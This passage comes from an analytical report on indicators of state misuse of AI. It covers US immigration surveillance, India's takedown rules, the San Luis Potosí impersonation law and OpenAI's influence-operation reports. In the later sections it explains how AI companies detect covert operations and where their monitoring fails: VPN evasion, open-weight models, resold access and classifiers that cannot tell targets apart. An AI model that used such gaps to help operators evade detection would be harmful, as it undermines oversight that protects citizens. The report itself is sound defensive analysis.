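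DHS lists neither system as "high-impact". Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) explains that, under White House budget office rules, this label covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Systems without the label don't have to meet the same standards for testing, monitoring and appeals. Whether a summary is a principal basis for a decision depends on whether the officer reads the original, which an inventory cannot show.

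Governments scored people before language models existed. From February 2019 until it retired the tool in 2026, ICE used a "Hurricane Score" to grade noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. Such a score has to be trained on past cases, but a language model can rank people using only an instruction and some text, so an official could rank journalists by hostility to the government in an afternoon. The results would be unreliable. Suppose a country produces a million posts a week and 200 of them threaten real violence. A model that catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags one harmless post in 200 would flag 180 threats and about 5,000 harmless posts, so fewer than 4% of the flagged posts would be threats.

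Contracts often don't make clear which kind of AI an agency has bought. *ICE Turns to AI for Social Media Surveillance* (Zhukova, 2025) reports a $5.7 million deal for software that monitors billions of posts. *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance questions* (Kimery, 2026) describes an ICE contract with Hootsuite, a social media management company, for AI monitoring, image recognition and analysis of old posts. "AI" in either contract could mean an older classifier. Coders should record a generative model only if the documents name one or describe users asking questions in plain language, as the Pen-Link notice does. ICE's Mobile Fortify app and its number-plate tool belong with older surveillance AI.

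### What each kind of source can show

Tender databases show what an agency wants before it can use it, but much less about what it does afterwards. ICE set out its requirements in the Pen-Link notice but gave no price. *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) relied on documents that only FedScoop had received to describe a six-year-old contract that was a building block of DHS's present surveillance system. Language models will make tender databases a weaker source, because an agency that already pays for a general office assistant can start summarising files on activists without buying anything else.

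Few governments publish an inventory of their AI systems as the United States does, and changes between versions are more useful to a monitor than any single version. In July 2026, according to FedScoop, ICE moved its number-plate tool, in operation since September 2025, from "deployed" back to "pilot" and deleted the entries on safeguards without explanation. Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards. The same update upgraded an airport screening tool to high-impact, which brought stricter requirements. A retired entry does not prove that the work has stopped. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Palantir awarded $30 million to build ImmigrationOS surveillance platform for ICE* cites the American Immigration Council, an advocacy group, as reporting that DHS had marked some programmes inactive in 2025 while moving their functions into large vendor platforms.

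Freedom-of-information requests can provide evidence about the middle stages, but answers take months and most laws let police withhold operational details. Monitors will learn more if they ask for totals, such as the number of searches by stated purpose, and send the same request every year. Police in healthy democracies often refuse, so a single refusal is weak evidence, but a refusal from a force that answered the year before shows a change in its behaviour.

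Export records and suppliers' contracts can expose purchases that the buyer never announced. *Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia Collectively Spend Over $1 billion* uses contracts to trace surveillance technology that governments in the five countries had used against opposition politicians and journalists. But leaked papers, rather than export records, confirmed that a Chinese company had supplied Myanmar with the technology behind China's internet filter, Freedom House reported. A government that uses a foreign language model over the internet imports no equipment, so customs data will not show that use.

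Leaks give the closest view of actual use but are the easiest evidence to forge. 404 Media's account of ELITE is a good model because it combined leaked ICE material with procurement records and an ICE official's sworn testimony. Secrecy doesn't always follow regime type. Sania and colleagues found more technical detail about China's IJOP than about the US system Flock, whose workings a private company keeps secret.

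Court filings mix evidence with argument. In UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), three American unions allege that the State Department and DHS use AI to search the posts of visa holders and permanent residents for opinions the government dislikes. Coders should not score an allegation, but they can check the sources in its footnotes. One footnote cites a July 2025 post by Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, saying that officials were working continuously to revoke or deny the visas of foreigners "who espouse hatred for America". The post is good evidence that officials select people by opinion, but it does not show that AI does the selecting. Coders should also record the government's denials. In March 2026 Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, told a House committee that her department was not creating a database of protesters, according to a letter from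 the Office of Rep. Goldman (2026).

No judge reviews the US government's warrantless purchases of commercial data. Patel (2026) warns in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that the Pentagon could use its commercial language models to surveil Americans.

### Telling misuse from ordinary police work

Governments say that these tools solve crimes, which is often true. According to NDTV's *Advanced AI systems to license plate readers*, DHS says they help officers identify people, analyse large amounts of data and follow leads faster. Monitors who treat all police technology as a threat will therefore be unconvincing. But the same tools can also be used to find protesters, so their usefulness against crime does not rule out misuse.

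The best test is how police choose the people they search for, which the misuse scale already uses. *The global net*, a newsletter on digital surveillance, reports two examples (Anna, 2026). British police scanned faces at a football match between Chelsea and Tottenham, and Indian police used face recognition to identify and arrest people on their way to protests. The football scan is a search of the general public, which is level 2. The Indian arrests would be level 3 if a second source confirmed that police chose people because they were going to protest.

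Police forces also differ in how they handle a tool's errors. 404 Media reported that Mobile Fortify misidentified a woman twice during one immigration raid, yet ICE treats its results as a "definitive" determination of immigration status. In ordinary police work, a match is a lead that officers must confirm, and a defendant can learn about it and challenge it. A force should also be able to show who outside it approved the search, how many searches led to charges, and for which offences.

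A tool can pass all these tests in everyday use and still serve a second purpose. Sfera did collect fares, for example, and had about 320,000 users by May 2023. Coders should apply the tests to how police use a tool at demonstrations and in cases involving journalists or the opposition, even if it has a good record on burglary.

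## Indicators in law and oversight

Agencies can use surveillance tools in secret, but a government usually has to publish a law that gives it new powers. Laws and appointments may therefore give the earliest warning of any indicator. They are easy to find but hard to interpret, because most have counterparts in healthy democracies.

The table sets out four kinds worth tracking. The last column is a proposal, and its numbers are guesses.

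| Kind | Ordinary version | What counts as a positive |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on AI content | Labels on realistic AI media; removal of fake intimate images when the victim asks | Officials can order political content removed without a court, or the law makes it a crime to harm an official's reputation or public trust in institutions |
| Powers to identify people online | Age checks by a choice of methods | The only permitted method ties accounts to a state identity record |
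| Exemptions for the state | Secrecy for defence and intelligence | An agency or use that had to report no longer does, and no outside body inspects it instead |
| Removal or defunding of bodies that object | New members when terms end; cuts that fall on everyone | A body loses its head, its quorum or a third of its budget within a year of opposing the government |

For any such law, a monitor should ask who makes the decisions, how quickly, what appeal is allowed, and whom officials first use it against. The first three can be learned from the text as soon as the law is published. The first target is known only when officials bring a case, which is late for a warning but is by far the best evidence of the law's purpose.

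### India: labels, and removal in three hours

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) notified new rules on AI-generated media on 10 February 2026, effective ten days later. Platforms must label AI media realistic enough to pass for a real person or event, and the largest platforms must ask uploaders to declare such media (SCC Online, 2026). Platforms must also block AI media that deceptively depict real people or events. Routine editing is exempt. MeitY's Q&A document, *IT Act & Rules*, cites deepfake fraud, AI-made intimate images and misinformation that threatens public order as reasons for the rules. These are real problems, and many US states also have disclosure rules for political ads.

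The same amendment cut the deadline for complying with official removal demands from 36 hours to three. The change covers all unlawful content, whether or not AI made it. Telecom Live's *Social media firms must remove ‘unlawful , hurtful’ content within three hours* reports that the three-hour deadline was not in the October 2025 draft and appeared only in the final text. Anyone following the consultation would have expected the labels but had only ten days' notice of the shorter deadline.

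For years, only courts and the IT and broadcasting ministries in India could order the removal of online content, on narrow grounds such as national security (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026, *What is Modi’s automated takedown law*). In 2023 the government let federal and state agencies, including the police, send notices about content barred under any law, and in 2024 it opened a website, Sahyog, to carry them. When the Supreme Court upheld the older blocking power in 2015, it relied on safeguards such as reasoned written orders and a chance for the speaker to be heard (Sinha, 2026, *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*). The newer route bypasses these safeguards. Agencies sent platforms roughly 298,000 web addresses through it between March and July 2026. State authorities sent 82% of these, and the ruling party's rivals govern some states, so the total does not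 measure what the national government wanted removed.

The short deadline matters because a platform risks more by leaving a post up than by removing it. If it leaves up a post that an officer has called unlawful, it can lose "safe harbour", its legal protection from liability for what users post. The rules impose no comparable penalty for removing a lawful post, and MeitY confirms that automated removal under the rules does not endanger safe harbour. Vesteinsson also concludes that three hours leave little time for careful evaluation and push platforms towards removal.

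Big platforms, which once had only to "endeavour" to use automated tools, must now use them to find and remove anything "exactly identical" to material already taken down. One officer's notice about one post can therefore lead platforms to remove copies by thousands of people whose posts no officer has seen. The rules do call for "appropriate human oversight" and periodic checks of the tools for accuracy and bias.

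Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, against 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes this 130-fold rise to automatic detection of "100% identical copies" and not to more legal requests, so official orders probably rose far less. Google's count of items that the Indian authorities formally asked it to remove is a better guide to official demand. It passed 65,000 in the same half-year, the highest ever. Meta restricted more items in Indonesia, 20.6 million, but over 20 million of those concerned alleged illegal gambling.

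Evidence about who is affected by the removals comes mostly from people who object to them. On 25 November the youth wing of Congress, the main opposition party, asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the automation rule. Its petition lists posts that Meta made unavailable, including a birthday greeting and a wedding invitation. The youth wing says the posts have only the name or photograph of the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi, in common. Meta has told the party that it is neutral and is only following Indian law. The ruling Bharatiya Janata Party has not commented on the suit, though it called Congress's protests vandalism. The pattern may have an innocent explanation. If the software matches single images, one photograph in a removed post could lead to the removal of every harmless post that reuses it, though that would not explain the removal of a post that shares only the name. Instagram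 also restricted the account of a well-known cartoonist and took down Supreme Court coverage by the news site LiveLaw. Nobody outside Meta knows what share of the 5.44 million was political.

Platforms were blocking critics before the new rules. Early in February, Instagram briefly blocked the news site The Wire in India over a cartoon mocking Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to SFLC.in's *Shrinking Digital Space for Humor, Satire, Parody, Sarcasm, and Irony in India*. By April, platforms had withheld the accounts of satirists, independent journalists and an opposition legislator, according to OPB's *India cracks down on satirists* (2026), which quotes a researcher as saying that most users never learn why. A monitor therefore often cannot tell which legal power was used for a given block.

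The secrecy also makes appeals harder. Orders under the older power are confidential, and Verfassungsblog (2026) notes that without a reasoned order a user has little to challenge in court. On the newer notices, Surya (2026) reports in *Delimitation bill posts to book cover* that a freedom-of-information query about Sahyog went unanswered and that only one police station replied to questions sent to the Delhi police.

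Courts can still correct individual cases. Bar & Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order* reports on a Haryana news company whose Facebook page a police superintendent had ordered blocked. The police said that one of the company's directors, a suspect in an extortion case, was using the page to intimidate the victim. On 5 October the High Court set the order aside, holding that only an officer of at least Deputy Inspector General rank may send such a notice and that the user must get a copy. Platforms must obey these notices within three hours, but this one, dated 21 August, took about six weeks to overturn. The Congress suit will not be heard again until 18 January, shortly before state elections due in early 2027.

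India's rules count as a warning sign under the test in the table. Their labelling requirements don't contribute to that result, so a monitor who counted labelling laws would have missed the reason for it. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act also sets a short removal deadline, 48 hours, but the person shown in an intimate image is the one who can trigger it. Even that law worries civil society groups, because it lacks safeguards against false reports.

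### San Luis Potosí: an impersonation law and its first defendants

Laws against AI impersonation are common, and the one in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí looked unremarkable in summary. The full text is in CNDH's *Acción de Inconstitucionalidad* (2025), a court challenge by Mexico's National Human Rights Commission (CNDH). The state published three new crimes on 18 November 2025:

- using AI to simulate a real person's image or voice without consent (one to three years in prison)
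- spreading AI-made disinformation in order to cause public alarm (two to five years)
- using AI to fake statements or acts by the authorities in order to damage public trust in institutions (three to six years)

Each crime has an exception for journalism, parody and political criticism. The exception to the first crime fails if prosecutors show intent to harm someone's honour, reputation or private life. A report that a governor takes bribes will harm the governor's reputation if anyone believes it, so a prosecutor can dispute the exception in the cases where a journalist needs it.

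On 21 May 2026, state police in San Luis Potosí, Mexico, arrested Eréndira Reyes, who runs a Facebook news page, and her daughter Alejandra Hermosillo, also a journalist. The prosecutor's office alleged illegal manipulation of "the digital identity of the victim", whom it did not name. Local reporters told the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) that the case concerned a video in which a gang accused Governor Ricardo Gallardo of corruption. Gallardo had said that AI was used to manipulate his image in it. Neither his office nor the prosecutor's replied to CPJ, according to its *Journalists in Mexican state of San Luis Potosí jailed* (2026). Mexico Daily Post's *Journalists in San Luis Potosí are accused of political persecution* (2026) reports that press-freedom groups counted three arrests within 48 hours and at least eight more warrants. CPJ could not confirm the warrants.

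The reporters' account does not fit the law well. The video circulated the month before the state created the crime, and the first crime covers people who use AI or automated software to make or spread a simulation. Someone who reported on another person's video would seem not to be covered, unless posting on Facebook counts as using automated software. The prosecutor may have other evidence, but a broad definition lets police arrest people before a trial settles whether the law applies.

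The first known arrests came six months after publication, which is useful warning that a law will be abused, but using an AI law against reporters is not itself a use of AI. Neither the arrests nor India's removals would raise a state's score on either track of the misuse scale, because the scale has no level for censorship. Such laws may still matter to a forecaster because they silence people who would report on a forged video or a leaked search log. Whether escalation tends to follow is untested. Both cases drew attention because of how officials used the powers, so they cannot show how often similar laws stay harmless.

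The wording alone would not have distinguished San Luis Potosí's law from Minnesota's deepfake law, which also depends on an intent to injure a candidate. The difference was that, by the reporters' account, the first known defendants in San Luis Potosí were journalists and the apparent victim was the head of the state government.

### Türkiye: age checks through a state portal

Ten of the 38 countries in the latest *Freedom on the Net* had proposed, passed or implemented age checks for social media or other non-pornographic content by June 2026. Such laws are too common to be a warning sign by themselves, and their stated aim of protecting children is usually sincere.

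Australia's ban on social media for under-16s is the natural comparison. Under the law, platforms must take "reasonable steps" to check ages and are expected to collect as little data as possible. The regulator's guidance lists several acceptable methods, some of which still require face scans or identity documents. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed a breach that may have exposed 70,000 identity photographs. Such leaks seriously harm privacy, but they do not give the police a list of who runs which account.

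Türkiye's April bill on under-15s, which still needed final approval at the end of May, allows only one method of checking age, the state's e-Devlet identity portal. Every adult would have to use it too, which would end anonymous accounts. A monitor should log the bill as a provisional positive on the day it passed, and confirm it only when the final text is in force with the portal still the only method.

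Whether people can challenge a law in court also matters. Nineteen US states had passed age checks for social media by June 2026, and lawsuits had paused most of them, usually because a district court thought they would violate the right to free speech. A government that expects its courts to pause a law has a reason to write a milder one. Hungary's 2025 assembly law, which allowed face recognition at banned gatherings, is similar to Türkiye's bill because both let the state identify people who would otherwise be anonymous.

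### Exemptions from AI inventories

US agencies must publish AI inventories, but Atkinson and O'Bryan point out that the requirement excludes the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national-security uses at any agency, and that auditors have found the published inventories incomplete or inaccurate. The usual argument for such exclusions is that a public list would show adversaries what a country can do. The European Union's AI Act also excludes military, defence and national-security systems.

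The American exclusion is therefore unremarkable, and it dates from the 2020 order that created the inventories, so it is not evidence of a recent change. Reclassifying a reported use as excluded is more informative. If the Department of Homeland Security, which does report, relabelled its social media monitoring as national security, the entry would disappear from the inventory while the monitoring continued. ICE's relabelling of its number-plate tool as a "pilot" was a smaller step of this sort.

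A monitor should then check whether anyone outside the agency can still see the exempt use, such as a judge or a parliamentary committee meeting in private. With such a body in place, the exemption hides the use only from the public. (A government may also seek exemption from private rules, by pressing AI companies to drop their usage limits.)

### Bodies that could object

The fourth kind of indicator is a change in the staffing or budgets of the bodies that would apply these checks. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews US counter-terrorism surveillance, leaving it without a quorum. The administration argued that the president could remove them at will. New governments everywhere replace officials, so a monitor should check whether the terms had expired, how long the seats stay empty and whether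 the body can still act. A monitor should also compare budget cuts across agencies, because a 30% cut to a data protection office is weak evidence of targeting if every agency lost 30%.

San Luis Potosí shows a weakness in this indicator, because the watchdog there was working. CNDH (2025) warned on 15 November, three days before the state published its AI law, that vague terms such as "disinformation" could inhibit public debate. It took the law to the Supreme Court on 17 December. The following June, the law's sponsor, Héctor Serrano, still insisted that it remained in force until the court ruled otherwise (Pulso San Luis, 2026, *Ley Serrano, "vigente mientras la Corte no diga lo contrario"*). In July he called it the most innovative law of recent times (Godina, 2026, *Pese a derogación, Serrano defiende ley que regula uso de IA*). After protests, the state congress repealed it at the end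 of that month and promised public forums on a replacement (Juarez, 2026, *Congreso de San Luis Potosí deroga la Ley Serrano sobre inteligencia artificial*). A monitor who checked only whether the commission was independent and funded would have missed the problem, even though the commission had publicly warned about the law six months before the arrests.

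## What AI companies can see in their own data

The indicators so far depend on public material, such as a video, a tender or a law. A company that serves a model over the internet also has the requests used to produce material with that model. If a press office asks the model for forty comments in the voices of forty different pensioners, the comments appear to readers to come from forty people, but the company has a record of the request, the account that made it and the time.

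### From a cluster of accounts to a published report

OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) is a useful case because the audience was domestic. The company banned ChatGPT accounts that it connected to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing firm in the Philippines. The accounts had written comments that mostly praised President Bongbong Marcos or criticised his vice-president, Sara Duterte.

Investigators look for repeated tasks because a single comment about a president reveals little. OpenAI said in its October 2025 report that it studies patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. The Comm&Sense accounts asked ChatGPT to analyse posts about political events and suggest themes for replies. They then asked for comments in bulk on each theme, typically ten words or fewer, in English and Taglish (a mix of Tagalog and English). These requests show that somebody was producing political comments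 in volume, but they don't prove deception, since an open campaign might want the same comments for its volunteers. The deception happens when someone posts the comments under false names, on a platform that another company runs.

Investigators can also group accounts that share devices, network addresses, payment cards or near-identical requests. One person or organisation usually controls such a group, though unrelated accounts can look the same if they share an office connection or a reseller. A card may reveal who pays, and a network address suggests a country, but a careful operator can disguise both. The Russian operators whom OpenAI banned in August 2026 had used VPNs, which route traffic through another country, to get around the company's restrictions, according to *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

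Location data is less useful for finding governments that target their own citizens than for finding those that target foreigners. When an account in Russia writes as a British voter, the mismatch is a clue, but there is no mismatch when an account in Manila writes as a Filipino voter.

Tips from platforms, journalists or researchers help because they start from the published text, which the company can search for in its own records. If a Facebook comment matches an output word for word, the company knows which account generated it. Such a match is probably the strongest evidence available, but it is possible only if the operator used that company's model and posted the text unedited.

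Human investigators then have to connect the accounts to activity outside the company's data. In the Philippine case, they found five TikTok channels, active since about mid-February 2025, that posted the same videos with different captions. Dozens of other TikTok accounts replied with the generated comments. The operators had also asked ChatGPT to write sales pitches describing five channels created to promote the president's agenda. Such requests can expose an operation even when its posting accounts are well hidden, but the claims in a pitch may be exaggerated, so investigators still had to find the channels.

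OpenAI traced the activity to the firm, Comm&Sense, but did not identify its client, referring only to a "presumed current client". The mix of political and commercial material suggested a public relations business with several customers. Comm&Sense had not answered a request for comment when the Philippine newspaper the Inquirer published *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov’t drive*. The client's identity would be in contracts and bank records, which an AI company can't demand. Without a documented link to the government, the firm does not pass the proxy test proposed earlier. OpenAI's report is also only one source. TikTok or Meta could provide a second from their own login records, and a reporter could document the link to the government by finding a public contract with the firm.

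Banning accounts seldom ends the operation. OpenAI believes the Philippine operators tried several times to come back. A Russian operation it calls "Stop News", which it first wrote about in October 2024, was back a year later. After a ban, the company also loses sight of what the operators do next, since they may move to a competitor's model.

OpenAI published its findings on 5 June 2025, nearly four months after the channels started. By then the network had posted thousands of comments, most of which got no replies, likes or shares. OpenAI put the network in category 2 of Nimmo's scale of spread, which is for activity on several platforms that few real people engage with.

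### Whom the published operations targeted

The table lists seven operations that OpenAI described between June 2025 and August 2026. Besides the Philippine case and a monitoring project from the October 2025 report, the other five come from *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

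| Operation | Published | Likely origin | Audience or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Five | June 2025 | Philippines | Filipinos |
| Proposals to monitor social media | October 2025 | China | Unclear; users of six platforms |
| Stop News | October 2025 | Russia | Africa and the United Kingdom |
| Rybar content farm | February 2026 | Russia | Probably foreign readers, since much of the work was translation |
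| Data Center Bandwagon | June 2026 | China | Americans, and Chinese people overseas |
| A second group of accounts in the same report | June 2026 | China | Debate about American technology policy |
| International Burke Institute | August 2026 | Russia | Probably foreign readers; the content attacked Western countries |

Only High Five clearly targeted the domestic public. The monitoring proposals may have done so too, and some of the overseas Chinese targeted by the "Data Center Bandwagon" network are presumably Chinese citizens. These cases are only a sample from one company. The June 2025 report alone had ten cases, including scams and cyber operations.

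One in seven is not a reliable estimate of the domestic share of state misuse, because domestic operations are harder to find for the reason given above and companies may be looking for foreign ones instead. OpenAI presents its June 2026 findings as a way to help others disrupt "foreign threat actors". The other six originated in China and Russia, which are long-established autocracies, so a monitor can learn little about backsliding democracies from these reports.

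### Four indicators for companies

Companies could do better by looking for signs defined in advance. The four below are untested proposals, and their numbers are guesses. An account is "government-linked" if a public body or the ruling party registered it or pays for it, or if its owner passes the proxy test.

| Indicator | What counts as a positive | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting citizens by political view | A government-linked account asks for code, a plan or a trial run that sorts people or their posts by support for the government | Opinion research; protecting officials from threats |
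| From drafting to impersonation | An account that used to draft official text asks twice in 90 days for posts in the voice of invented citizens or a named opponent | Debate practice; training staff to spot fakes |
| Growth before elections | In the six months before a national vote, requests for political persuasion from government-linked accounts grow at least twice as fast as all use in the country | Ordinary campaigning by a party that adopted AI late |
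| Requests to lift limits | A public body asks in writing for the removal of a limit on watching or impersonating its own citizens | A wish for uniform contract terms |

Requests to sort people by their politics come first because they may precede any use. Listing real people this way would already be surveillance level 3, so the indicator counts only the preparation. The monitoring proposals in OpenAI's October 2025 report suggest that people do use commercial chatbots to prepare, even when they don't use them for the monitoring itself. Some of the proposals covered people's movements. Security executive Cory Kennedy said such proposals show how governments might use AI for "population tracking and narrative control" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

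A move from drafting to impersonation is easier to date. A ministry that asks for a press release about a new hospital, or for ten versions of it, is doing its job. Asking for testimonials from ten invented patients is a move to impersonation, even if nobody has posted them yet. The country reaches media level 2 when the posts appear under false names, and level 3 when they include invented quotes from a named opponent.

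Growth in requests from government-linked accounts has to be measured against growth in the country's total use. Suppose these accounts make 4,000 requests for political persuasion in one half-year and 8,000 in the next, just before a vote. If total use in the country rose from 1 million requests to 1.6 million over the same period, the accounts' persuasion requests doubled, but their share of the total rose only from 0.4% to 0.5%. This is likely to be the noisiest of the four indicators, since any party writes more before an election, and it is best used to decide which accounts a person should review.

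The two indicators based on what accounts write would not have flagged High Five, because Comm&Sense was a marketing firm with no proven tie to the government. The operation was found through ordinary investigation of repeated tasks.

### The dispute over Claude and domestic surveillance

Requests to lift limits usually stay in private correspondence, but one became public in early 2026, involving Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the best chronology.

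The Department had used a version called Claude Gov since March 2025. Its terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to agree. Otherwise the Department would label it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

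Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI, and offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Anthropic had also told officials that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. DW reported that the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called AI-driven mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the Pentagon had "no interest" in it. Parnell also described the request as "common-sense" and said that no company would dictate how the Pentagon makes operational decisions (Salcedo 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*).

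The two sides may have meant different things by "mass surveillance". Amodei's example was buying commercial records without a warrant, which is legal. If Parnell meant only surveillance that is already illegal, both statements can be true, and the disagreement is about who decides on surveillance that is legal but that Amodei counts as mass surveillance.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced the supply chain label. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted the next day, describes a contract that permits "all lawful purposes" but not "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic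 talks* (2026) reported critics' objection that this left out public information. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that rules out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased personal data. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use the service without a new agreement. The new wording covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so it does little to address Anthropic's worry that a model collects more than its user meant to.

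The courts have since divided. The Department had used two laws to exclude Anthropic. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the label under one of them, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticism. The court noted that Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, had written "we are very close here" to Amodei the day after the formal determination. Michael said after the ruling that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Thayer (2026) defended the government for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

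On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other label by two votes to one. The majority concluded that the Department had acted over a contract term it thought essential, not over the company's support for regulation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). It also found that the law required no bad motive, and that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing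 on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse thought the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The dispute clearly meets the fourth indicator, but it is modest evidence that anyone planned to watch Americans. On 9 January, Hegseth had ordered the same "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, so the request did not single out surveillance. A request to remove only the surveillance limit would be much stronger evidence. The punishment of a supplier that refused deserves its own entry, because it makes refusing riskier for other companies.

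### What never reaches the company's records

Amodei also wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two limits had not restricted the Department's use of Claude. But Anthropic had little way of knowing. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Once the model is in place, Anthropic can't change it or shut it down. The judge took this as a reason to doubt that Anthropic could sabotage military systems. The lack of access also means that Anthropic could not have detected a breach of the rule it fought to keep.

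Anthropic's other source of information was conversation. The Department complained, among other things, that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which media reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to that use, and Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Michael still cited the question as a reason to doubt the company, which gives other suppliers a reason not to ask similar questions.

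OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that the Department respects its limits because its models run only in the cloud, with its own safety software and with cleared staff involved. That would be an improvement over a purely contractual limit. But a classifier can't distinguish a request to summarize a suspected spy's posts from a request to summarize a critic's, and cleared staff are not free to publish what they learn. If the Department broke the terms, OpenAI's stated remedy would be to end the contract.

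Developers of open-weight models can't see how people use them, because anyone can download a model and run it on their own computers, without an account that a company could log or ban. Ten-word comments don't require the strongest model available, so the operators who appear in company reports are likely to be careless or to see nothing wrong in what they do. A fall in detected cases could mean that governments have switched to open-weight models.

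Operators also spread their work. "Stop News" used other companies' tools to make its videos, so OpenAI saw only part of the campaign.

AI companies also have trouble detecting state misuse that goes through contractors. A request from a marketing firm or a software company looks commercial even if the end user is an interior ministry, and the persona service that Anthropic shut down also worked for paying clients. Companies could reduce this problem by requiring business customers to declare any government body they serve. A dishonest firm would lie, but that would breach its contract, and a breach is easier to prove than propaganda.

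Finally, the state may be a customer or a regulator. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025 was worth up to $200 million. Within days of Trump's order, agencies including the Treasury, NASA and the nuclear regulator stopped using its models. A company deciding whether to publish a report on a government customer will have that loss in mind. Companies also have reasons to present themselves as braver or safer than their competitors, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did when describing this dispute. Public rules may not fix this conflict of interest. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would have the Secretary of Defense set reporting requirements for large AI contractors. That would leave the customer to decide what its suppliers report.

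An easy improvement would be for each company to list, by country, the kinds of government use it cannot inspect. Monitors could then treat a lack of reports about those uses as missing data rather than evidence that no misuse occurred.

### The privacy objection

All this requires companies to examine what people write to chatbots, which can include things they tell nobody else. A company that labels accounts by their political ties also creates a list that a backsliding government would want, and a compliant court could order the company to hand it over. For this reason, the proposed growth indicator compares government-linked accounts with all use in the country, although opposition use would be a better comparison. The indicator still requires labelling public bodies and the ruling party, which is itself risky.

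Staged review reduces the intrusion by having a person read conversations only when software that scans for patterns finds several signs together. It does not reduce the number of people whose conversations are scanned.

Publishing only totals protects individuals better, provided that readers can't work out the small numbers the company withholds. If it reports 40 suspicious accounts in a region of four countries and gives 14, 12 and 11 for three of them, anyone can calculate that the fourth has 3. In a country with a single government customer, even a rounded total may identify the ministry. That is acceptable, but it may not be acceptable to expose the junior official who typed the requests.

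Outsiders can't check the totals, which is a reason to use independent auditors. An auditor could test a random sample of closed cases on the company's premises to see whether the evidence supports each finding, without taking any data away. The sample should include cases the company dropped, since pressure from a customer would show up there. To audit a classified system, the auditor needs a clearance from the same government whose use is being audited. For a system like Claude Gov, a cleared inspector who answered to the legislature or a court could read the risk scores without seeing the prompts. This would work while the legislature and courts still act independently, but much less well once the government has captured them.

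Deleting data early is the simplest way to keep it from being seized. But testing an indicator requires old records from countries where misuse escalated and from countries where it didn't. A company could keep monthly counts for each indicator and delete the conversations and account labels behind them. This would preserve enough for a basic test, but the company couldn't recount past months if an indicator's definition turned out to be wrong.

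## Hungary, 2024 to 2026: a full test of the indicators

Hungary is the best-documented case for testing the indicators. Local newsrooms, fact-checkers and researchers recorded, often with exact dates, how the ruling party Fidesz and its allies used AI before voters removed them in April 2026. The test makes the indicators look slightly better than they are, because they were written after that election, when anyone choosing thresholds already knew what had happened.

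### The challenger, 2024 to mid-2025

Because V-Dem rated Hungary an electoral autocracy, a monitor would have been watching it long before 2024.

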